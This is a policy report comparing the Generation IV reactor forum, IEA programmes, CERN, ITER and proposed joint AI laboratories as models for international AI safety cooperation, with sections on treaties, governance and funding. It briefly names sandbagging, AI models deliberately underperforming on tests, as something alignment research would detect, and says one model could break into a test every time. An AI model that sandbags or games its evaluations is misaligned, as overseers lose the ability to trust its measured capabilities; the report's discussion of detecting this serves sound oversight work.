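The project on materials for very-high-temperature reactors shows that signatories can agree on strong sharing rules in a project arrangement, the lowest level of agreement. Corwin (2025), in *Gen IV International Forum Interactions*, lists ten current signatories, including bodies from Australia, China, Japan and the United States. The arrangement obliges them to put their results in a common database, the Gen IV Materials Handbook. For each task, they also state what they will deliver, how many staff they will assign and what they expect to spend. Outsiders can see the data only if the signatory that contributed it agrees. A South African reactor company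 and a Canadian ministry have left the project, and the others carried on.

By July 2025 the signatories had uploaded 481 individual reports, 21 joint ones and more than 10,000 sets of test data. French, American and Korean results provided most of the evidence for adding Alloy 617, a nickel alloy, to the American engineering code for high-temperature reactors, the first new construction material of its kind in the code for 20 years. Corwin values the data at well over $300 million, but he co-chairs the project and does not estimate what the members would have produced separately, so the figure shows the scale of the database rather than the members' savings.

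Members pay for nearly all of this work out of their own research budgets. Both treaties make every activity subject to the availability of funds and staff, so a government can cut its reactor programme without breaching either one. The European Commission told EU governments in 2005 that the treaty contained no compulsory payments, and that the only shared cost was the secretariat at the NEA, which members could largely cover by lending staff. The treaty therefore commits members to following agreed procedures much more than to doing a set amount of research.

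The rules for disputes are similarly light. Governments that disagree about the treaty must consult each other, and the treaty gives no court or arbitrator the power to make a final decision. Participants in a project can choose a stronger method if they all agree in writing. These rules can work when each participant employs its own staff and keeps its own equipment, because a dispute will seldom leave one of them with a large loss. They would work less well if one participant had leaked another's most valuable secrets.

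### How Russia came to be outside

Russia joined the 2005 treaty in December 2009. The treaty initially ran for ten years, and in 2015 the members extended it to 28 February 2025. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2025) reports that in early 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several members said they could no longer collaborate fruitfully with Russia. In April the forum's governing committee, the Policy Group, asked its chair to find an alternative to another extension, and the NEA told Russia that the other parties did not intend to keep working with it.

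The other members could not expel Russia, because the treaty had no clause for removing a member and any amendment needed the agreement of all parties, including Russia. General treaty law allows the other parties to act together against a state that has seriously breached an agreement, but invading another country is hard to describe as a breach of a treaty on reactor research. The members therefore let the old treaty expire and wrote a new one to take effect the next day.

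Negotiations ran from January to April 2024. The organisers invited China and South Africa, but neither took part. Annex C of the new treaty lists the 11 states and organisations entitled to sign and the agents they are expected to use. Russia is not listed. Other states can join only after three years, and only by unanimous decision.

The 2001 charter was a further problem. By then it had no end date, so if the others had withdrawn, Russia might have stayed and run a second forum under the old rules. The 2005 treaty also relied on the charter for its governing bodies. The negotiators solved both problems by setting up the Policy Group, the Experts Group and the secretariat in the new treaty and declaring that the charter no longer represented a political commitment among the parties.

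The 2005 treaty allowed unfinished projects to continue after it expired, which would have left a legal basis for projects with Russian participants. To prevent this, governments undertook to have their agents sign new arrangements based on the old ones but without Russia, which the Commission calls a "clean break". British ministers presented the new agreement to Parliament in January 2025 as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Framework Agreement for International Collaboration on Research and Development of Generation IV* (2025).

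| Subject | 2005 treaty | 2025 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any state or group of states in the forum | The 11 on the list; others by unanimous invitation after three years |
| Changing an implementing agent | Needs the agreement of all parties | Takes effect after 90 days unless someone objects |
| Admitting a company to a project | Unanimous steering committee for that reactor | Consensus of the Policy Group |
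| Effect when a government withdraws | Its agent leaves the system arrangements | Its agents, companies and laboratories leave all arrangements |
| Unfinished work at expiry | May continue | May continue if the parties decide so in writing |
| Extension | By agreement of the parties | Once three parties consent, for those that consent |

The rules on agents and companies are both meant to keep out unwanted participants. Without them, a government could have named a private company as its agent and given it access to the others' work. If any party objects to a new member's choice of an unlisted agent, the treaty does not take effect for that member until it proposes an agent the others accept.

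The United States and Britain signed the treaty in Baku in November 2024, during the COP29 climate conference. World Nuclear News' *USA and UK sign new Gen IV nuclear collaboration agreement* reported that nine other members were likely to follow. Canada, France, Japan and Switzerland signed on 29 January 2025, according to Nuclear News' *GIF agreement continues international cooperation on Gen IV systems* (2025), and the treaty took effect on 1 March. Magwood said members had worked on it for almost two years, even though the scientific programme was unchanged.

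Some members need much longer to join. Britain signed the original treaty in 2005 but took part through Euratom until October 2018, when it ratified the treaty as it prepared to leave Euratom. Euratom signed the 2015 extension almost 21 months late. The new treaty lets listed members that have not yet joined attend meetings as observers for three years, with one possible further year, and lets their laboratories stay in existing projects. Euratom needed this provision because the Council of the European Union's decision on joining, *Decyzja Rady (Euratom) 2025/2031* (2025), dates from 29 September 2025, seven months after the treaty took effect.

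When the old treaty ended, 12 project arrangements were in force: four on very-high-temperature reactors, four on sodium-cooled reactors, and two each on supercritical-water and gas-cooled fast reactors. A thirteenth had expired. Corwin's slides show the same 12 project boards in July 2025, so 12 is the best available count of projects now running. Twenty-five years after the forum's first meeting, the members still had only memoranda of understanding for lead-cooled and molten salt reactors.

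The 2025 treaty still does not let the parties expel or suspend one another. If the others no longer want to work with a current party, they can withdraw with six months' notice and set up a new arrangement without it, or wait until the treaty expires in 2035. Russia remained a party for three years after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### The International Energy Agency's version

The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses a similar design, but without an overarching research treaty. It has about 40 Technology Collaboration Programmes, on subjects such as heat pumps, hydrogen and fusion. The agency's Governing Board of member governments adopts one set of rules for all of them. Each programme has its own founding contract, traditionally called an *implementing agreement*, and carries out its research through separate tasks, usually set out in annexes to that contract.

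Governments can sign the contract themselves or designate another body, such as a ministry, a university or a company. These participants are called *contracting parties*. Companies and other organisations without a government's designation can join as *sponsors*, who have somewhat fewer rights and cannot, for instance, chair a programme. An executive committee of the participants approves the work and the budget, and an *operating agent* manages each task. Participants can share costs, divide up the tasks, or do both.

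The IEA's system differs from the Generation IV treaty mainly in where the common rules come from. Generation IV governments had to negotiate a treaty and, in many cases, ratify it. In the IEA, a committee of governments approves each new programme, which can start once a few participants have signed. The committee also decides whether to renew each programme, normally for up to five years at a time, which gives governments a regular chance to close weak ones. The Generation IV members, by contrast, had to replace a treaty to change their partners.

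The IEA model has a weaker legal basis, because the common rules are decisions of an existing organisation and participants' obligations to each other depend on the individual contract. An AI version would also need a host organisation with the authority to adopt binding rules for its members' projects. NAAIMES has no governing board that could do this. The OECD is an obvious candidate, as it has long experience with both nuclear and energy research.

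### What carries over to AI

Separating general terms from project arrangements is even more useful for AI than for reactors, because institutes could write a new arrangement whenever the models change without reopening the general terms. But the forum's seven-year timetable would be far too slow. NAAIMES dates from November 2024, so on that timetable its first project would come in late 2031.

Governments could move faster if only a few of them had to agree at the start. The United States presented its draft in November 2004, and five governments signed it three months later. The new treaty took effect in 2025, about 14 months after formal negotiations began. Both treaties needed the consent of only three governments to enter into force. The drawback of moving quickly in 2004 was that one government wrote the text and the others had little chance to change it.

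The middle level fits AI badly because the subjects of AI testing change much faster than reactor types. The 2025 treaty covers the same six reactor types that the members chose in 2002, while NAAIMES moved from general knowledge questions to agents within about a year. A treaty that listed the fields of AI research would soon be out of date.

Two levels, with project agreements under a single framework agreement, would be simpler. The U.S. Department of Energy has published a fusion research agreement with Euratom that works this way. A coordinating committee approves each project agreement, which names the participants and sets the scope, costs and treatment of intellectual property. Every project could end up negotiating intellectual property rights from the beginning. Common terms on background information and results, which the committee could update, would avoid most of that work.

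Committees would also have to decide more quickly. As of 2009, the Policy Group usually met two or three times a year, and companies now need its consensus to join a project. A developer that offers a model for testing a few weeks before release cannot wait for the next meeting. Governments could let the institutes in a project admit companies, within limits the committee sets beforehand.

Implementing agents would work much as they do for reactors, because national AI institutes already exist and do the technical work. The rules for replacing an agent would matter more, because the institutes are young and governments are still changing them. A government might transfer the work to an intelligence agency, and its partners would want a chance to object before that agency received their test questions. They would probably also want to suspend sharing during the 90-day objection period, because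 AI can change a lot in that time.

The quarrel over Euratom could easily recur, because the European Union and France are both members of NAAIMES. In 2005 the Commission offered to promise that Euratom would not block a consensus among the other parties. In its eventual declaration, Euratom left this out and promised only that it and its member states in the treaty would harmonise their positions before significant decisions. Before scheduling the signing of an AI agreement, negotiators should settle whether the EU and its members have separate votes.

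A common database would be useful, but some of its contents would become outdated faster than others. Measurements of how graphite fractures remain valid for decades, while the December 2024 joint test of o1 reveals little about the models of late 2026. Even a good test can quickly stop being useful, as Zero Energy did once GPT-6.2 Astra could break into it every time. Logs, scoring methods and alignment methods, such as ways of detecting sandbagging, should stay useful for longer, although researchers would have to recheck the alignment methods on each new generation of models. Contributors would need to upload results within days or weeks, because an annual report would often come out after the model's successor.

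Each project could settle its own rights to results in much of alignment research, which mostly produces papers and software that participants want to publish. This is harder for evaluation, where the main question is who may see a finding about a company's model, and when. Under both Generation IV treaties, members are to share results with scientists everywhere, except those they withhold for national security, commercial or industrial reasons. For frontier models, that exception could cover most of the findings governments care about, so the framework agreement would at least have to guarantee that participating governments see serious findings.

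The rules on leaving need the most change. Six months' notice gives reactor laboratories time to finish their experiments, but an institute that has given a partner access to an unreleased model, or to details of a dangerous weakness, may need to stop sharing the same day. The agreement would need to let members suspend access immediately and explain afterwards. A member could abuse this power to put pressure on the others, so the agreement should also require a prompt review. Suspension cannot recover what a partner has already received, such as a copied file of model weights.

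The most important difference between the forum and AI institutes is who owns what they study. Magwood said that government ministries and laboratories did all the research when the forum began, so the signatories controlled most of what they promised to share. Companies have since taken over much of reactor development, and the forum's priority is now to pass its knowledge to them. He named intellectual property as a complication. AI institutes are in a harder position from the start, because no government can offer a company's model as its own background information.

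The 2025 treaty lets companies sign project arrangements directly. According to the European Commission, even companies from countries outside the treaty can do so. Under the same rule, an American developer could join a single project with Britain, Canada and Japan even if the United States had not signed the framework agreement, though the US government might still object.

Companies have some reasons to join. Corwin describes the shared materials research as precompetitive, meaning it addresses problems every builder must solve before competing on a product. Common test methods are similarly precompetitive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already complained about the lack of them. A company has much less to gain from letting several governments study its unreleased model in depth, especially if one of them might publish an embarrassing result. Once a company signs a project arrangement,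 the other participants can hold it to the terms, but they can't use the framework agreement to make it sign.

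## Standing international laboratories

States can create one permanent organisation with its own staff, budget and equipment instead of signing a new arrangement for each project. The usual models in proposals for AI are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Both have *legal personality*, so they can own property, sign contracts and go to court in their own name. The Generation IV forum, by contrast, has no laboratories of its own.

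### How states founded CERN and ITER

According to Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, CERN arose after the Second World War because European physicists wanted accelerators that were too expensive for any one country, and supporters of European unity wanted projects that countries could share. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint laboratory in 1949. In February 1952 governments signed an interim agreement that set up a council to plan it, and in July 1953 they signed the permanent treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). The treaty would take effect only once it had been ratified by at least seven states, including Switzerland as the host, that were together due to pay at least 75% of the contributions. This protected the early members from having to build a laboratory with too little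 money or no site. The treaty took effect in September 1954.

ITER took much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed working together on fusion at their 1985 summit in Geneva, and engineers then spent years on the design. On 21 November 2006, China, Euratom, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the treaty to build the reactor. Four days earlier, the European Commission had allowed the ITER organisation to hire staff, sign contracts and obtain licences in the EU before the treaty took effect (*Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement*, 2006). When the treaty was signed, it seemed likely to take effect in 2007 (CORDIS, *ITER parties sign agreement*). It did so that October, so the decision let the organisation start this work almost a year earlier.

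| | First proposal | Treaty signed | First research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1949 | 1953 | 1957 | 8 years |
| ITER | 1985 | 2006 | 2034 (planned in 2024) | 49 years |
| Generation IV (framework with project arrangements) | 2000 | 2005 | 2007 | 7 years |

CERN was almost as fast as the Generation IV forum, even though it had to build an accelerator first and the forum's members could use their existing laboratories. A joint AI laboratory would not need anything as difficult as a fusion reactor, and it could rent computers while it built its own. The time each project took to reach a signed agreement is therefore the better guide for AI. This was four years for CERN, five for Generation IV and 21 for ITER, whose founders had to reconcile most of the world's major powers rather than a small group of European states with a narrow subject, as at CERN.

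### Votes, staff and immunities

A council of member governments governs each organisation and appoints a Director-General to manage it. The two treaties divide power among the members quite differently.

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | One for each state | Weighted by contribution, when members cannot reach consensus |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | Unanimity |
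| Annual budget | Two-thirds of the members voting | Consensus, or a weighted vote |
| Shares of the cost | By national income, revised every three years | Agreed shares, changed only by unanimity |
| Admitting a member | Unanimity | Unanimity |
| Leaving | Notice possible after seven years | Notice possible after ten years, except for Euratom as host |
| Expelling a member | Two-thirds of all members, if it fails to meet its obligations | No provision |
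| Disputes between members | International Court of Justice, unless they agree otherwise | Consultation and mediation, then any procedure they agree on |

CERN's member states have equal votes, however much they pay. To reassure large contributors, the council can cap the share that any one state must pay towards a programme. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. ITER gives large contributors more voting weight, but its council must set the total budget for each phase unanimously, so any of the seven members can block an increase.

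The CERN convention also lets states choose which programmes to join. Each must join at least one in the basic programme, but it pays only for those it joins and usually has no vote on the rest. This gives members some of the freedom of a framework agreement inside a single organisation. An AI laboratory could, for example, have one programme on test methods for all its members and another on cyber attacks for only a few.

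Staff at CERN and ITER may not take instructions from any government, and the members promise not to try to influence them. A CERN physicist answers to CERN's Director-General, whereas researchers in a joint test between national institutes each answer to an employer at home. ITER is less strict in practice, because members can lend it staff, contracts last at most five years, and its Director-General must consider how posts are distributed among the members as well as candidates' qualifications.

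International organisations also have *privileges and immunities*, which are exemptions from some national taxes, lawsuits and other legal powers. CERN agrees these separately with each member. ITER's treaty provides whatever exemptions it needs to do its work, and a second agreement sets out the details. The European Commission's list of the six parties that adopted the final report of the talks on that agreement does not include the United States. ITER must still obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing, health and the environment.

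These exemptions would protect the laboratory but worry AI companies. ITER must compensate people for damage when it is legally liable, but its treaty preserves its immunity from lawsuits. If a joint AI laboratory had the same terms and leaked a company's model weights, the company might have a good claim but be unable to take it to court. Developers probably wouldn't trust the laboratory with weights unless it accepted binding arbitration in its contracts.

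Members of a standing laboratory cannot leave as easily as members of the Generation IV forum. A state that leaves ITER must still pay its share of the construction cost, and of the decommissioning cost if the reactor has started operating. This makes long projects safer for the partners who stay, but it can also tie states to partners they no longer want. Russia kept its seat at ITER after invading Ukraine in 2022, and the treaty gives the other members no way to remove it.

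### Stanford's research institute

Proposals for AI laboratories differ most in whether the laboratory would train frontier models itself. The most detailed plan for a laboratory that would not train them came from Stanford University in May 2022. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, turned an American government commission's idea into a plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI).

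An American university would host the institute, and its main sponsor would be the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. The United States would choose the first members from "like-minded" countries. Zhang and colleagues mention nine existing partners as candidates: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institute would have an on-site laboratory for basic and applied AI research and work on AI governance, and it would run workshops and fellowships.

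The American government would pay to set up the institute. Members would then contribute in proportion to their resources, partly in money and partly in computers, data or staff. Their governments would choose broad research priorities together, and an independent academic committee would choose the projects. A founding agreement would set the rules for intellectual property and data sharing.

MAIRI would be much easier to create than CERN because it would not need to become an international organisation. The NSF has already funded 18 national AI institutes through the same kind of agreement, at up to $4 million a year each, and most were operating within about two years of the first announcements. But an American university would host MAIRI under American law, and an American agency would be its largest funder. A change in US policy could therefore end the institute, even though other members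 would have seats on its governing body.

MAIRI would not be a safety laboratory either, though its research could include safety. Zhang and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT and were more concerned with privacy, discrimination and competition with authoritarian states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions a "CERN for AI Safety" as one possible kind of joint project but does not develop the idea. None of the main proposals is for a laboratory that would study only safety.

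### Laboratories that would train frontier models

Some researchers want a joint laboratory to be the only place where anyone may train the most powerful models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews three such proposals. All three would be part of a wider treaty restricting training elsewhere, so the members would have to include the countries where the leading developers work, above all the United States and China.

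Two of the three define the most powerful models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

- The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, takes its name from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a version by Miotti and Akash Wasil, only the consortium could train models above 10²⁴ FLOP.
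- Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have the sole right to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would also study alignment. Nobody, including the laboratory, could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed an international joint laboratory for models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and a ban on those with an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist.

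Bilge's safety laboratory would therefore build models as well as study them. Compute limits such as the upper limit in this proposal quickly become outdated. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The laboratory could have trained GPT-4, but a model that needed twice as much compute would have been illegal. Governments that adopted the limit today would have to decide what to do about the many models already in use that exceed it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid this problem by using levels of risk instead, but members would then have to agree on how to measure risk.

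Member states would presumably have to fund the laboratory, since the treaty would stop private investors from paying for rival models. This is the most ambitious use of a joint laboratory. Setting up the laboratory would be easier than enforcing a ban on rival models elsewhere, and without an enforceable ban the laboratory would only add one more developer.

Belfield proposes a smaller group, the United States and its allies. It would include Canada, Australia and European allies, as well as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies help make advanced chips. Governments would share the cost with investors and with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one large cluster of computers and train a frontier model on it as a pilot. If the pilot worked, they would build larger clusters and eventually bring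 in the remaining private and national projects.

Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme more than CERN. The United States leads that programme, and allies joined at three levels; those that paid more got more access to technology and contracts. Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions in an AI partnership, because it might be outvoted under equal or weighted voting. Allies could raise objections or withdraw. The computing cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it.

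Belfield compares his partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgments, and some depend on the allies having real influence. For example, he argues that a leader could not easily plan a secret first strike if several governments had to know about it. This argument is less convincing if the allies hear about decisions only after Washington has made them. He also acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

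*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes the opposite, a partnership that leaves the United States out. The plan, published in November 2025 by 29 researchers from universities and institutes in several countries, is for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills and resources that cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. It argues that unless these countries work together, they will depend on foreign systems or fall behind by avoiding them. They would jointly train frontier models at a few main sites. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and might receive rights to use the models in proportion to their contributions.

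According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, while the other six G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The EU planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap considerably if they were built on time and the partnership could use them. But the EU's commitments were worth just over €20 billion by the blueprint's estimate, while American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Most of the chips would also have to come from American companies, so a partnership meant to reduce dependence on the United States would need the US government's permission to expand.

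The paper responds that the partnership need not match this spending. It could look for more efficient methods and concentrate on making models reliable enough for hospitals or governments, a market that, in the paper's view, the leading companies neglect. Even if the partnership never reached the frontier, members would gain skilled staff, data and infrastructure. These are good arguments for investing in AI together, but weaker ones for a frontier laboratory, because members could get most of those benefits without trying to build the largest models.

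Staff at a laboratory that trains its own models can inspect the weights, repeat parts of the training and publish what they find without asking a company, which is a large advantage for safety research. But their findings may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1, whose developers use different data and methods. The laboratory would also be creating another powerful model, which would carry risks of the kind the laboratory studies.

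### How far the comparison with CERN holds

Particle physicists shared a laboratory because progress eventually required higher energies, and no university or small country could afford an accelerator large enough to reach them. Belfield sees a similar pattern in AI, where the cost of training frontier models already exceeds academic budgets. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, although they warn that the figures are unreliable.

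The comparison is fairly good for training frontier models but much weaker for studying them, because researchers can do many evaluations and a good deal of alignment research on rented computers. AI computers also become outdated much faster than particle accelerators. CERN still uses the proton synchrotron it started in 1959, whereas AI developers replace their chips every few years. The blueprint's projection is based on the assumption that the cost of a leading cluster grows 1.9-fold each year. If that continued through four years of negotiation, as long as CERN's founders needed, a budget that could buy a leading cluster at the start would cover only about one-thirteenth of the cost of one at the end.

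CERN's convention also requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and excludes work for military purposes. Members may withhold their own information for security reasons. Much alignment research could follow the same rule, but a laboratory that trained frontier models could not, because it would have to keep the weights secret. Abecassis and colleagues add that leading developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, so a joint laboratory that published everything would share its work with competitors without receiving theirs.

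A third, closely related difference is that high-energy physics has little direct commercial or military value. Nuclear research in the early 1950s included bombs and reactors, so CERN's founders limited the organisation to fundamental research, mainly on high-energy particles. Belfield considers frontier AI a strategic asset and thinks theft and espionage would make a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

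ITER shows that rivals can sometimes share a technology with economic value. Its members, which include China, Russia and the United States, may use what they receive only for peaceful purposes, and none has to transfer anything against its own export laws. But commercial fusion power was decades away when they signed, whereas frontier models already earn money and find weaknesses in computer networks. Founders of an AI laboratory could follow CERN's example and choose a narrow subject, such as how to detect sandbagging. They would have to make sure the research stayed within that subject, since some alignment methods also make models more useful.

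Finally, a particle physicist who wants to work on the largest accelerator has few other employers to choose from, while an AI researcher can go to a company that pays far more and has the best models. Abecassis and colleagues think a public mission, good salaries and large computers would bring people back, and they point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure exaggerates the pool, because it includes anyone born elsewhere who now works for an American company. More usefully, they cite Meta, which seems to have struggled to reach the frontier despite its money and computers, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. The British institute's work suggests that a public body can attract enough skilled people to test frontier models, but training such models would take many more.

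Security would make recruitment harder. Belfield notes that staff in the most protected government facilities undergo intrusive vetting, leave their own devices outside and may work in rooms without windows. Some facilities accept only citizens of the host country. An international laboratory could not apply that rule without losing much of its purpose.

### Computing power and secure rooms

Despite these differences, a joint laboratory could own computers and secure facilities that a small state could never afford, which is the best argument for having one. Most NAAIMES members are much closer to a small state's position than to Britain's. They may have good researchers but no cluster on which to retrain a large open-weight model, and no building where a company would let them examine a secret one.

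The cost is manageable if the laboratory does not try to train frontier models. Suppose a group of states built a cluster for $300 million, a tenth of what the leading cluster cost in 2025. If members contributed in proportion to national income, as CERN's do, a state with 2% of the group's income would pay $6 million towards the cluster, plus 2% of the running costs. Its researchers could then use a facility fifty times larger than the state could have built alone for the same money. The laboratory would have to replace the chips regularly, so members would need to commit money for many years, as CERN's members do.

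Good security may be even harder for a small state to provide. The American research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield judged in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Protection against determined states requires the fourth or fifth. Few national institutes could pay for that, and a developer would probably rather protect its weights in one joint facility than in ten national ones.

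A single facility is also a more attractive target, and the host government could use its control over visas, electricity and imports to put pressure on the laboratory. The founders would need a detailed agreement with the host, including a promise not to seize equipment or data. If the chips came from the United States, the founders would also want export licences that lasted as long as the laboratory. An export clause like ITER's would not help, because it lets each member follow its own export laws.

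States that want only computing time can get it sooner through a project arrangement, by paying to use a national machine such as Jupiter, Germany's supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips. But the owner could later need the machine for something else or fall out with its partners. A common organisation would protect members from this, because they would jointly own the computers and vote on their use.

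Governments would not have to choose a permanent structure at the start. CERN's founders worked under an interim agreement for more than two years, planning the laboratory while they negotiated its permanent rules. A few AI institutes could similarly begin with a project arrangement on borrowed computers, and their governments could create an organisation once they knew how much computing power and security the research needed. As CERN did, they could give states that had paid for the early work a right to join.

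## Paying for joint research and awarding the contracts

Governments have to decide who pays and whose researchers get the money, whether they sign project arrangements or set up a laboratory. This is difficult because the best researchers may not work in the states that pay the most. Governments have tried common funds, shared tasks, guaranteed contracts for each state's industry, contributions of equipment, and joint purchasing. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund with foreign, corporate and charitable partners, comes closest to a joint budget for AI safety research.

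### Common funds

With a *common fund*, governments pay into one budget and a single body chooses the projects, regardless of where the researchers work. The EU's research programmes are the largest example. Member states pay for them through the EU budget, mostly in proportion to national income, and independent experts score the applications.

This tends to send money to countries that already have strong universities. Under Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020, the 13 countries that had joined the EU since 2004 received only about 5% of the funding. The EU set aside about 3% of the next programme's budget to help countries with weaker research systems. In 2022, the European Court of Auditors reviewed the help given under Horizon 2020 and concluded that lasting change would depend mainly on what national governments did.

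Some European funders use a *virtual common pot* instead. They run one competition and rank all the applications together, but each country pays only for its own researchers. Finance ministries like this because no money leaves the country. But if the best applications come from one country and its budget runs out, the funders have to skip some of them and support weaker ones elsewhere.

### Sharing tasks or costs

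The Technology Collaboration Programmes of the International Energy Agency (IEA) let participants pay for research in two ways. Under *cost-sharing*, participants pay into a joint budget that funds work done for all of them. Under *task-sharing*, each participant does an agreed part of the work at its own expense.

Cost-sharing suits a facility that governments want to build only once. In the 1970s, Britain, the United States and West Germany shared the cost of building an experimental coal-burning plant at Grimethorpe in Yorkshire.

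Task-sharing suits work that participants can divide up. In the 2000s, for instance, the IEA's wind programme asked research groups in several countries to simulate the same offshore turbine, each with its own software. The groups then compared their results and looked for the causes of any differences. The joint tests by national AI institutes worked similarly. Participants in a task-sharing project usually pay only a small coordination fee, so a country can join without a new budget.

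Task-sharing makes each part of the work depend on a different national budget. If one government cuts its funding, the others may have to wait or do the missing part themselves. The total cost is also hard to calculate, because participants count staff time and overheads differently.

### Guaranteed contracts at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) has a common budget but uses *geographic return*, a rule that contracts go to a member state's firms and laboratories in proportion to what that state paid. ESA measures this with a return coefficient:

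return coefficient = a state's share of the value of contracts ÷ its share of contributions

If a state pays 10% of the budget and its companies win 8% of the contracts, its coefficient is 0.8. ESA's founding convention set that as the minimum, and member states later raised it. ESA also weights contracts by their technological interest, so it cannot satisfy a state by giving that state's companies only routine work.

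Geographic return makes it easier for governments to pay. ESA members must all contribute to its science programme, but they can choose whether to join most other programmes and how much to put in. A minister can tell parliament that most of the money will come back as jobs and skills at home.

The rule can also lead ESA to choose a supplier for its nationality, or to split a job among more companies than necessary. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission on European competitiveness recommended phasing out geographic return because it spread the work too thinly and did not always favour the best companies.

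The clearest official evidence of delay comes from Galileo, the satellite navigation system that the EU developed with ESA. In 2009 the European Court of Auditors found that the development phase was five years late and that its estimated cost had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. The auditors found that governments had intervened on behalf of their own industries, which delayed decisions and led to compromises that caused problems later. They also blamed a badly prepared partnership with private companies, so the figures do not show how much geographic return alone cost.

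ESA has since tried choosing companies before governments set their contributions. In July 2025 it shortlisted five rocket makers, and in November member states decided how much to pay towards each. This lets ESA exclude companies it does not consider good enough, but governments still mostly backed companies from their own countries.

### Contributions in equipment at ITER

An *in-kind contribution* is one made in equipment, staff or work instead of cash. ITER's members planned to make about 90% of their contributions to the fusion reactor in kind. Euratom is responsible for about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members for about 9% each.

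The members agreed in advance how much credit each component would earn, measured in a special accounting unit. A member receives that credit when it delivers the component, whatever it actually spent, so it has a good reason to control its own costs. It has much less reason to avoid delaying the others, because a late component can hold up the whole reactor while the member responsible pays only a small part of the extra cost.

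Members also wanted to learn how to make the most advanced parts, so they divided some of that work among themselves. Europe and South Korea are making the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and Europe and Japan made its largest magnets. In 2022 engineers reported that some vessel sections did not match the design closely enough to weld together and that pipes in the thermal shields had cracked. They had to lift out a section they had already installed. Such problems are harder to prevent when several national agencies oversee different factories, though they can also happen with a single supplier.

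In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the estimated cost of the American contribution to ITER had risen by almost $3 billion since 2006, to about $4 billion, and that its completion had slipped by 20 years. This was partly because officials made the first estimates before the designs were complete. The members later gave ITER's Director-General a reserve fund for design changes, so he no longer had to persuade a member to pay for each one.

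Nobody knows the total cost of ITER, because not all members publish what they spend. In 2018 an American official put it at $65 billion, about three times the ITER organisation's estimate.

In-kind contributions to AI research would mostly be computing time, staff and access to models. They would be easier to combine than reactor parts, because a project can usually replace a late batch of computing time by renting more. But they would be harder to value, because a computing credit with a list price of £1 million may cost the cloud company much less to provide, and prices for the same amount of work change quickly. Governments would do better to credit a contribution at what the project would otherwise have paid for it on the day of delivery.

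### Joint purchasing

Governments can also ask one authority to negotiate and sign contracts for all of them. After some EU countries had trouble obtaining vaccines in the 2009 influenza pandemic, the EU set up a Joint Procurement Agreement in 2014. Under it, the Commission runs the tender for a medicine or protective equipment, and each participating country then places its own orders.

The EU used a separate arrangement to buy Covid-19 vaccines. In June 2020 member states authorised the Commission to negotiate for them and agreed not to bargain separately with the same manufacturers. By November 2021 the Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the EU had obtained the doses it needed, but had started later than Britain and the United States. It also found that the Commission had little leverage when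 manufacturers delivered late.

Small countries gained most from buying jointly, since they would have had little bargaining power alone. But a joint contract can commit countries to buying more than they want. Poland refused further doses from Pfizer in 2022, and the company sued it the following year. A group of AI institutes that bought several years of computing time could have a similar dispute if one of them lost interest or needed a different kind of chip.

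Governments can set up a permanent organisation for joint purchasing. The Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation (OCCAR), which France, Germany, Italy and Britain founded in 1996, manages weapons programmes for groups of European countries. Its members try to balance the work among their countries over several programmes and years, and have agreed not to calculate geographic return for each programme. This gives OCCAR more freedom to choose the best supplier for each contract.

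This has not prevented delays. In 2003 OCCAR ordered 180 A400M military transport aircraft for seven countries, at a fixed price of about €20 billion. The first one arrived in 2013, about four years late, and by then the governments had agreed to provide another €3.5 billion. The aircraft was technically ambitious and had a new engine, so the case mainly shows that using a single buyer does not remove a project's technical difficulties.

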